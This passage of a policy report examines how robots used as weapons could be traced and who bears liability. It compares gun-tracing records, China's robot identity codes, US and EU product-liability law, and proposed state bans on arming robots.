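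Firearms tracing shows the limits of serial numbers when there is no register of owners. When American police recover a gun, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) asks the manufacturer which wholesaler received it, then asks the wholesaler for the dealer and the dealer for the buyer. The trace normally ends there, because federal law forbids ATF to build a national register of gun owners and private sellers in many states need not keep any record.

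ATF's 2023 study of firearms trafficking covered about 1.9 million guns that police had recovered and asked the bureau to trace between 2017 and 2021. The bureau identified the first retail buyer of about three-quarters of them. When it also knew who was found with the gun, that person was not the first buyer in nearly nine cases out of ten. Unlike gun dealers, robot dealers have no legal duty to keep such sales records. If robots changed hands as often, even complete records would usually identify someone who had already passed the robot on. Police could still ask that person, who may remember the next buyer.

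Many people don't comply when they are required to register things they already own. New York required owners of certain semi-automatic rifles to register them by April 2014. State figures released the next year showed about 44,500 registered weapons, while the gun industry's trade association estimated that the state had about a million. The association opposed the law and may have exaggerated, but even if the true number was a quarter of its estimate, owners had registered fewer than one in five. Robots lack the political history of guns, and compliance might be higher if owners had to register to get updates. People planning to misuse a robot would still be the least likely to register.

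Home-made products can also be hard to trace. Police recovered and submitted for tracing about 1,600 home-made guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, and most had no serial number. Robots built from open designs such as Arcadian have no manufacturer to assign one either.

### China's identity codes

China has gone furthest towards a register of robots. In May 2026 a committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) launched a national platform that gives each humanoid a 29-character code. According to Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026), two characters identify the country, four the company, six the model and seventeen the individual robot. Every humanoid sold or used in China must be on the platform, under a rule of "no code, no market access". Makers must recall robots when they discover common defects,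 and nobody may refurbish and resell a scrapped robot.

More than 100 companies had joined the scheme by June, and 28,000 robots had codes. Unitree, which could not trace a Go1 in 2022, had connected all its machines, according to 周's *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (2026). SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, as a deputy chairman of the committee behind the scheme.

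That system applies to humanoids, so it would not have covered the Go1 in Moscow, which is a robot dog. It governs sales and use inside China, but Wang told a state newspaper in 2025 that half of Unitree's annual sales came from abroad. A foreign police force could read the code on a recovered humanoid and learn its maker and model, but would need help from China or the maker to learn more. It is also unclear whether a private owner in China has to report a resale. If not, the record may stop at the first buyer, as American gun records do.

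On 6 November 2026 the ministry published draft rules that would widen the scheme to every robot leaving a factory, including industrial, service and special-purpose machines, and give each its own code, according to IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码* (2026). The wider scheme would cover robot dogs. The coding standard is formally voluntary, but the outlet notes that it becomes binding in practice once an official rule refers to it.

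On 2 December the ministry followed with MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), a notice of nine planned mandatory standards for humanoids. It invited comments from 3 to 9 December. The notice concerns plans to write the standards, so their detailed requirements are still to come. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, lists the subjects, and three of them bear on tracing:

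- The ethics standard would require a tamper-proof identifier on each robot, so that officials can trace an incident to whoever is responsible.
- A standard on data recording could preserve evidence of what a robot was doing, much as a flight recorder does, if it specifies the right data.
- A standard on whole-machine management could settle who must update the record when a robot is repaired, sold or scrapped.

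The identifier's usefulness will depend on where makers put it. If it exists only in the controller's software, an owner can remove it by installing another controller. A number engraved on the frame survives a software change, but an owner can grind it off. An owner can also build one working robot from the parts of three. American gun law deals with this by treating one part, the frame or receiver, as the firearm and requiring the serial number there. Regulators would need to choose a robot part too, preferably one that is expensive to replace, and could also require a matching number in the motors' signed firmware.

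Tying the identifier to parts makes independent repair harder. 周 reports that under the existing Chinese standard, a repairer who replaces a key component must obtain authorisation, bind the code to the robot again and retest it. This keeps the record accurate and makes it harder to assemble an untraceable robot, but it also prevents independent workshops from finishing such repairs without permission. If the maker gives that permission, it can favour its own workshops, as Newag's critics accuse it of doing with trains. As with paired parts, letting repairers register replacements without the maker's approval would avoid this. The ban on reselling refurbished scrap also disadvantages schools and hobbyists, who often rely on old machines.

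The privacy objection concerns how much the record contains. According to The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code*, the platform also logs joint wear, battery status and the robot's AI training history. Biometric Update's *China creates digital ID for humanoid robots* describes the result as "a continuous data relationship" between the state and the machine. If a humanoid cares for someone at home, its movement and charging records could reveal when that person gets up, goes out or falls ill. The planned ethics standard would require encrypting biometric data and deleting stored data within set periods, but it could conflict with a standard that requires robots to keep records for investigators.

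Tracing an owner takes far less information. A register could hold the serial number, the current owner's contact details and the date of the last transfer, and its operator could release the name only to someone with a legal reason to ask. Even that much can do harm if it leaks. In June 2022 California's Department of Justice accidentally exposed the personal details of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed guns. From a leaked list of robot owners, burglars could learn which homes contain an expensive machine, and a hostile government could learn which laboratories and police forces use which model.

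## Liability of makers, sellers and users

Liability makes someone pay for harm after it happens, which gives people who expect to pay a reason to prevent it. Nobody has to monitor the robot, because the injury itself reveals the misuse. A claim does not depend on a network connection, the robot's software or a chain of contracts. In 1916 New York's highest court let an injured driver sue Buick over a car he had bought from a dealer, and American courts have since generally allowed negligence claims by people who never dealt with the maker. The injured person still has to find out whose robot it was, although a robot left at the scene is easier to trace than one in a video.

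### How much of the loss a maker must bear

Suppose a maker could register every owner and run a system of expiring permissions for $2 million a year. Without this control, armed robots cause five incidents a year, each doing $1 million of harm. If the control prevented all five, it would save $5 million for $2 million. The maker, however, compares its $2 million only with the part of the $5 million that it would have to pay itself. The control pays for the maker only if it bears more than 40 per cent of the loss:

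smallest share = yearly cost of the control ÷ (incidents prevented × loss per incident)

A less effective control needs a larger share.

| Incidents prevented, out of five | Harm avoided | Share above which the control pays for the maker |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5 million | 40% |
| 4 | $4 million | 50% |
| 3 | $3 million | 67% |
| 2 | $2 million | 100% |

The maker's incentive to include the control depends on the share of victims' losses it expects to pay on average. If victims trace the robot and sue the maker in 60 per cent of cases, win half of those lawsuits, and recover half of their loss from the maker when they win, that share is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15 per cent. The maker would then expect to pay $750,000 a year and would save money by leaving the control out.

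Lost sales give the maker more reason to prevent misuse. If each incident also cost the maker $300,000 in profit, it would lose $1.5 million a year before any lawsuit, and a share of just over 10 per cent would justify the control. This may partly explain why Boston Dynamics, whose name people recognise, does more to prevent misuse than its cheaper rivals.

American judges sometimes reason in a similar way. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. On the figures above, leaving out the control would be careless, provided the maker owed the victims a duty of care, which is harder to decide.

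### Foreseeable misuse and altered machines

People injured by a product in the United States can usually sue its maker for negligence or for selling a defective product. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many state courts consult, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without that alternative. Makers must also allow for foreseeable misuse, such as people standing on a chair.

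Tesla lost a large case of this kind in 2025. A driver using its Autopilot system had reached for a dropped phone, driven through a junction in Florida and killed a woman standing beside a parked car. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should not have let Autopilot work on roads it was not designed for. The jury put the compensation at $129 million, held Tesla responsible for 33 per cent of it and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla contested the verdict. A 33 per cent share would not justify the control in the example above, but with punitive damages the award against Tesla exceeded the whole loss.

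A person shot by an armed robot could easily show that the maker foresaw the danger, at least if the maker had signed the 2022 letter warning about armed robots. Showing that the maker should have sold a safer design would be harder, because no sensor reliably distinguishes a gun from a camera of the same weight. A claim would be stronger where software could have prevented the harm, for example if a robot ran into someone at a speed the maker could have limited.

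Makers also have a defence when someone has altered the product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand in a plastic-moulding machine after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court held that a maker is not liable for changes that destroy a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". Other states let a jury decide whether a foreseeable alteration should excuse the maker.

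The same New York court narrowed the defence in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998). A supermarket had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and a 17-year-old employee lost his hand. The court held that the maker could still be liable for failing to warn against using the grinder without its guard.

An owner who installs a controller without the maker's speed limit is doing something similar to removing a machine's safety guard. In New York, the maker would probably not be liable for defective design, but it would be wise to warn buyers which limits are lost if they replace its software. A warning about guns would add little, since everyone knows that they are dangerous.

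### When the harm is a crime

Most people who hurt someone with an armed robot would be committing a crime, and courts often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the causal link between the maker and the injury. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the Port Authority, which owned the building, sued the makers of fertiliser products the bombers had used. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in 1999, reasoning that the products were not dangerous as sold, that the bombers had turned them into an explosive, and that the makers had no duty to guard against that.

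After the attacks of September 2001, victims claimed that Boeing's cockpit doors were too weak to keep hijackers out, and in 2003 a federal judge refused to dismiss the claim. Hijacking was a known danger, and the doors were meant partly to keep intruders out, so the hijackers' crime did not automatically excuse Boeing.

The two rulings suggest that a robot maker is more exposed to liability when a stranger takes over someone else's robot through a security flaw than when an owner bolts a gun to a robot dog. The owner resembles the bombers, because he has turned an ordinary product into a weapon. The stranger is more like the hijackers, since the controller is supposed to keep strangers out. After the flaws that researchers found in Unitree's robots, a maker could hardly call such an attack unforeseeable.

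### The gun makers' immunity

American firearms makers have much stronger protection. In 2005, after a series of lawsuits by cities, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA), which bars most suits against makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. The law has several exceptions. One, discussed in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), allows a suit if the company knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of firearms and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm.

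Mexico tried to use this exception against seven American gun makers and a distributor. As Celis (2025) describes it, Mexico argued that the companies had failed to take reasonable care to prevent gun trafficking into Mexico, and its complaint mainly alleged that they had aided and abetted other people's crimes. On 5 June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies, reversing an appeals court that had let some claims proceed, according to Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*.

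Justice Elena Kagan's opinion accepted that the makers may have known some dealers sold to traffickers. But it found that continuing to supply the trade in general did not amount to helping with particular crimes, and that Mexico had not identified specific illegal sales the companies had assisted. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that Mexico's failure to identify any statutory violations defeated its claim, according to the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' organisation.

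Robot makers have no such immunity, because the 2005 act covers only firearms, ammunition and their parts. Someone shot by a gun mounted on a robot dog might therefore be able to sue the robot's maker but not the gun's. The robot maker could still argue that the shooter's crime was the real cause of the injury. If that argument failed, it might be the only company left in the case that could pay damages.

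Some victims have overcome the gun makers' immunity by using state statutes. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School sued Remington over its advertising of the rifle under Connecticut's unfair trade practices law, and settled for $73 million in 2022. Since 2021, New York has required gun companies to use reasonable controls against unlawful possession and use of their products, and a federal appeals court upheld that law in 2025. A state could impose the same duty on robot makers. Courts would then have a written standard to apply, instead of having to decide for themselves whether a maker owes a duty to a stranger whom a customer has shot.

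### What a seller knew

Under negligent entrustment, people are liable if they supply something to a person who they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. Gun sellers' immunity from lawsuits has an exception for such cases. In 2012 Janet Delana begged a Missouri gun shop not to sell a gun to her mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter one, and within hours she had killed her father. The state's highest court let the negligent entrustment claim go ahead in 2016, and the shop settled for $2.2 million.

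A robot dealer's liability risk depends on what the customer has revealed. A dealer who receives an email asking whether the payload rails will hold a rifle, and then ships the robot, is in a weak legal position if the customer shoots someone. A private owner who sells a used robot after the same conversation is in a similar position. MSCHF told Boston Dynamics only that it was planning a creative project, which would not make most sellers suspect a gun.

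The rule therefore favors sellers that ask no questions. A dealer that asks every customer about intended uses will sometimes get an alarming answer and have to refuse a sale, while a web shop that asks nothing rarely learns enough to be liable. Courts can infer knowledge from obvious warning signs, but they do not generally require a seller of ordinary goods to investigate. A law that required sellers to ask a few standard questions and keep the answers would remove this advantage.

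States also disagree about whether the rule covers outright sales. Some apply it only to people who keep a right to control the item, such as someone who lends a car. In those states, a company that leases robots could be liable, but one that sells them may not be. A lessor would have a weak defence in any state if it saw a video of its robot carrying a gun and did not use its right to repossess the robot.

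Dealers also matter because a state's courts may lack jurisdiction over the maker. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear a worker's claim against a British company whose metal-cutting machine had injured his hand, because the company had sold through an American distributor and had not targeted the state. A Chinese robot maker that sells through an independent importer could raise the same objection. Many states let injured people sue any commercial seller of a defective product, so the importer may have to pay and then try to recover the money from the maker.

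### The new European rules

The European Union is replacing its 1985 law on defective products. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to pass national laws applying the new rules, which cover products placed on the market after that date. Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness.

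Three changes matter for robots. Software now counts as a product, so a company that sells a walking controller is liable as a maker even if it doesn't build robots. A maker's responsibility can continue after the sale for as long as the product stays under its control. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then supplies it to others takes on the maker's liability.

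Under the directive, a maker has control over a product if it "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", itself or through somebody else (EUR-Lex). Makers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. According to IBF Solutions, a product safety consultancy, a maker that still has control loses this defence if the defect comes from missing updates that were necessary for safety.

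| What happens after the sale | Who is liable |
|---|---|
| The maker's own update makes the robot fall on someone | The maker |
| The maker leaves a dangerous security flaw unrepaired, and a stranger uses it to injure someone | The maker, and the stranger's crime does not reduce its liability to the victim |
| The maker supplies a repair, but the owner never installs it | Probably not the maker, for harm that the repair would have prevented |
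| A dealer installs a different controller that makes the robot more dangerous, then resells it | The dealer, as if it were the maker, except for defects in parts the change did not affect |
| A private owner arms his own robot and shoots someone | The owner, under national criminal law and the ordinary law of fault |

The last row shows how a weapon ban is usually broken, and the directive does little about it. A robot is not defective merely because it can carry a gun. An owner who arms a robot for his own use doesn't become its maker either, because he hasn't supplied it to anyone. A workshop that sold armed robots would be liable as their maker.

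Resale does not bring an older robot under the new rules. A Spot first sold in Germany in 2025 stays under the old law when its third owner buys it in 2030, unless someone has substantially modified it. For several years, then, liability for two identical robots may differ depending on when each first went on sale.

If a member state misses the deadline, injured people there generally cannot rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. States keep their own rules on fault and on compensation for pain and suffering, and they may choose whether a maker can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time.

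### Who becomes the maker of a modified machine

The directive relies partly on safety law to decide which modifications are substantial. For robots, the main law will be the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), due to apply from 20 January 2027. Under it, a physical or digital change is substantial if the maker did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk so that the machine needs certain further protective measures. A business that makes such a change must meet a manufacturer's obligations, including a new risk assessment, technical documents and a declaration that the machine complies. Private people who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt.

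A new balance controller that allowed a humanoid to move faster near people could meet this definition. However, the definition excludes changes the maker foresaw, and Unitree's education models and Spot's research licence exist so that customers can replace the balance controller. A customer who does so could argue that the maker planned for the change. A maker that invites changes may therefore keep more of the responsibility than one that forbids them, unless it states clearly which changes its risk assessment covered.

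The regulation will also require machinery to record interventions in its software, so an investigator may be able to tell whether the maker's controller or someone else's was running when a person was hurt. But an owner who replaces the whole computer can remove this record.

The regulation does not cover weapons. A company that sold a robot with a built-in gun would mainly have to comply with national weapons law, which in most European countries would forbid selling it to the public.

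### Whether giving up the remote link pays

In Europe, makers that keep control of their robots through updates stay responsible for them longer, so they might seem better off selling robots they can never reach again. They would then be unable to stop a robot that someone had armed, so the law would be discouraging their most effective form of control.

Makers have some incentive to do without a remote link, but it is smaller than it looks. Most dangerous software flaws are present when the product leaves the factory, even if nobody finds them for years, and the maker is liable for those with or without a link. Having no link frees it from liability only for defects that arise later, for example when a new kind of attack makes a formerly sound security method unsafe. It also means the maker cannot repair its robots without recalling them. For a maker with thousands of robots in use, one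 serious flaw could cost more than years of updates.

Another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will close most of the remaining gap. From December 2027 it will require makers of connected products to deal with security flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. A maker could avoid this only by selling a robot that doesn't connect to any device or network, which few customers would want.

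Expiring permissions add a liability risk for the maker, because the directive also covers digital services that a product needs in order to work, such as the server that renews the permissions. If a server failure left a fire brigade's robot blocking an escape route, anyone injured as a result would have a claim against the maker.

American law imposes no general duty to update a product after sale, although a maker may have to warn owners about a danger it discovers later. But a company that undertakes to protect others can be liable for doing so carelessly. Suppose a maker advertises that it will disable armed robots, receives a clear video with a legible serial number, and does nothing for a month before the owner shoots someone. The victim could argue that the maker had undertaken to act and that people had relied on it. A maker with no remote link to its robots would not face this claim,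 so American law gives makers a stronger incentive than European law does to remain unable to intervene.

A legislature could correct this by protecting makers that act reasonably on reports. American copyright law similarly protects websites from liability for what their users post if the sites remove infringing material after a proper notice. A robot maker could be protected if it answered reports within a fixed time, recorded its decisions and stopped the robot when the evidence was good.

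### Bans on arming robots

A law against arming robots applies to whoever has the robot, including a third owner who has never heard of the maker's terms, and it applies even if the robot is offline or running another controller. Federal law has prohibited civilians from flying armed drones without authorisation since 2018, with civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but it does not cover ground robots. Several states have considered bills that would cover them.

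The Massachusetts bill H.5444, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), would make it a crime to "knowingly manufacture, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate" a robot equipped with a weapon. A first offence would carry 18 months to five years in custody, and a judge could not suspend the 18-month minimum. The maximum would rise to 15 years for a fourth offence. It would also be a crime to use any robot, armed or not, to threaten a crime or to criminally harass or physically restrain someone. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue for damages and recover their lawyers' fees if they won.

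Outlawing possession lets the police act before anyone gets hurt. Supporters of the bill cited a Phoenix teenager who pleaded guilty to planning an attack with an explosive-laden drone, according to Hoodline's *Beacon Hill Moves To Pull The Plug On Armed Robots* (2026). Prosecutors could already charge someone with planning an attack, but the bill would let them charge someone for possessing an armed machine, without proof of a plan.

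The bill would exempt the Department of Defense, the state's National Guard and defence companies working under federal contracts. The attorney general could grant waivers for education, entertainment and research into preventing weaponisation, so a group like MSCHF could apply for one before staging an event. Police could use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They would need a warrant to use a robot wherever a human officer would need one, and would have to report each use publicly.

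Its definitions are broad. A weapon is any device designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or physical injury, and the examples include chemical irritants. A robotic device is almost anything that moves and operates at a distance from its operator. A teenager who tapes a can of pepper spray to a remote-controlled car could therefore commit the same offence as someone who mounts a rifle on a humanoid. The compulsory 18 months would seem harsh for the teenager, and prosecutors could avoid it only by not bringing the charge.

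The House passed the bill 155 to 1 on 20 May 2026, according to House Speaker Ron Mariano's statement *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026). It then went to a Senate committee. In July the Senate added its own version, with prison terms of up to five years, to an economic development package, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026). The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reported that the package was heading for negotiations with the House.

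Bills that do not reach the governor by 5 January 2027 will expire. In mid-November, 13 were still in negotiations, and the House majority leader did not expect lawmakers to finish them all (Lisinski, 2026, *Lower your expectations*). Judging by its *Press Room* releases, the Massachusetts Legislature had announced no agreement on the economic development package by 3 December. Negotiators removed a similar ban from the Senate's 2024 economic development package, Hoodline reports.

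Other states have made less progress.

| Bill | Status | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts H.5444 | Passed by the House in May 2026, then sent to a Senate committee | 18 months to 5 years in custody for a first offence |
| Massachusetts Senate amendment 118 | Passed by the Senate in July 2026 as part of a larger package | Up to 5 years in prison |
| New York S3133 | In committee in January 2026 | $25,000 to $100,000 |
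| California AB 2681 | Vetoed in September 2024 | An infraction, the lowest class of offence |
| California SB 93 | Failed in February 2026 | Fine of $100 to $2,000 |

Police use has been the main point of dispute. Boston Dynamics sponsored California's first bill, which passed the Assembly 71 to 0 with no known opposition, according to a California Senate committee analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because it had no exception for the police, who sometimes use robots to drive armed suspects out of buildings with less-lethal force (statement quoted in Police Magazine, 2024). The second bill exempted government officials, academic researchers, film productions and some robot competitions, but it also failed. A Montana proposal would have barred both local police and private people from arming robots, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*.

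Boston Dynamics also testified for the Massachusetts bill, alongside two industry groups, according to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). A ban suits makers because it puts the duty on the person who arms the robot, leaves enforcement to the police and places no new obligations on the maker of an unarmed robot. This is not an argument against a ban, but it helps explain why makers who support one have not asked for stricter liability for themselves.

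### Users who are unknown, abroad or unable to pay

A ban or a lawsuit against the user works only if someone can identify and reach him. An owner who leaves a robot at the scene with its serial number ground off may never be identified. A user who operates the robot from another country may be identifiable but out of reach, because many countries do not extradite their own citizens or enforce every foreign judgment.

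The more common obstacle is that the user can't pay. Suppose a man with $30,000 in savings arms a used robot dog and injures someone who needs $1 million in care and lost earnings. Even if the victim wins the full amount, the man's savings would cover only 3 per cent of it. Liability insurance is unlikely to cover the rest, because household policies normally exclude harm that the insured person intended. The man also has less reason to be careful, since he can't lose more than he has. Prison may still deter him, which is a good reason to have a criminal ban as well as a right to sue.

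The rules for dividing damages determine who bears the shortfall. In some American states each defendant pays only its own share, so a maker that was 20 per cent at fault pays $200,000 and the victim bears most of the rest. In others the victim can collect everything from any defendant, at least in some kinds of case, and the same maker could pay nearly the full $1 million. For a maker 20 per cent at fault, the $2 million control in the example would not be worth its cost under the first rule but easily would be under the second. But a court would first have to find the maker at fault, which is unlikely for most armed robots.

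### Small makers and open designs

The strongest objection to putting more liability on makers is that only large makers could afford it. A control that costs $2 million a year adds about $360 to each robot if the maker sells 5,500 of them, roughly the number of humanoids Unitree shipped in 2025. For a start-up that sells 100, it adds $20,000 per robot. Projects such as Arcadian, which publish a design and sell nothing, have no revenue to pay for controls, insurance or lawyers.

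Fiorillo (2026), in *Testimony of Jason Fiorillo*, told Congress that Boston Dynamics' Spot dominated the research market from 2020 to 2022, until universities turned to Chinese robots that they saw as "good enough" and much cheaper. Fiorillo is the company's chief legal officer and was asking for help against those competitors, but his account still suggests that a heavy cost on cheap robots would fall largely on laboratories and students. Such a cost would also benefit companies like his, which already pay for screening and support.

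Supporters of liability can reply that a company's duties should grow with its control over the robot. A maker that can update a robot should repair its flaws, and one that sells a robot with open access to the joints should be responsible for the hardware and for giving honest warnings. Whoever installs a new controller and resells the robot should be responsible for that controller. The European directive already works roughly this way. It exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds the same software into a robot it sells is liable for the software's defects.

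A safe harbour would give small makers more certainty. It would protect a maker from claims over other people's crimes if the maker took certain steps, such as putting a serial number on each robot, recording which dealer received it and answering reports of misuse. These steps cost far less than $2 million a year, and a maker of 100 robots could manage them with a spreadsheet. But makers might do no more than the safe harbour requires. Gun makers are protected with hardly any conditions, which leaves them little incentive to prevent misuse. Lawmakers would therefore need to revise the list of steps as better controls became affordable.

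Insurance can compensate victims when the maker is too small to pay damages or the user has no money. Most countries require drivers to insure their cars, and many have a fund that compensates people hit by uninsured or unidentified drivers. If 50,000 robots were in use and caused $5 million of harm a year, an annual levy of $100 per robot would cover it. But a flat levy would give nobody a reason to prevent misuse, because everyone would pay the same. Insurers could charge less for robots that are registered or whose permissions expire, but they would need claims data to set the discounts, and armed robots have so far caused too few injuries to provide it.

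A levy would be hard to collect on a robot that someone built from published plans and printed parts. The same person is its maker, seller and user, and if he injures someone and cannot pay, only a fund that other owners pay into would compensate the victim.
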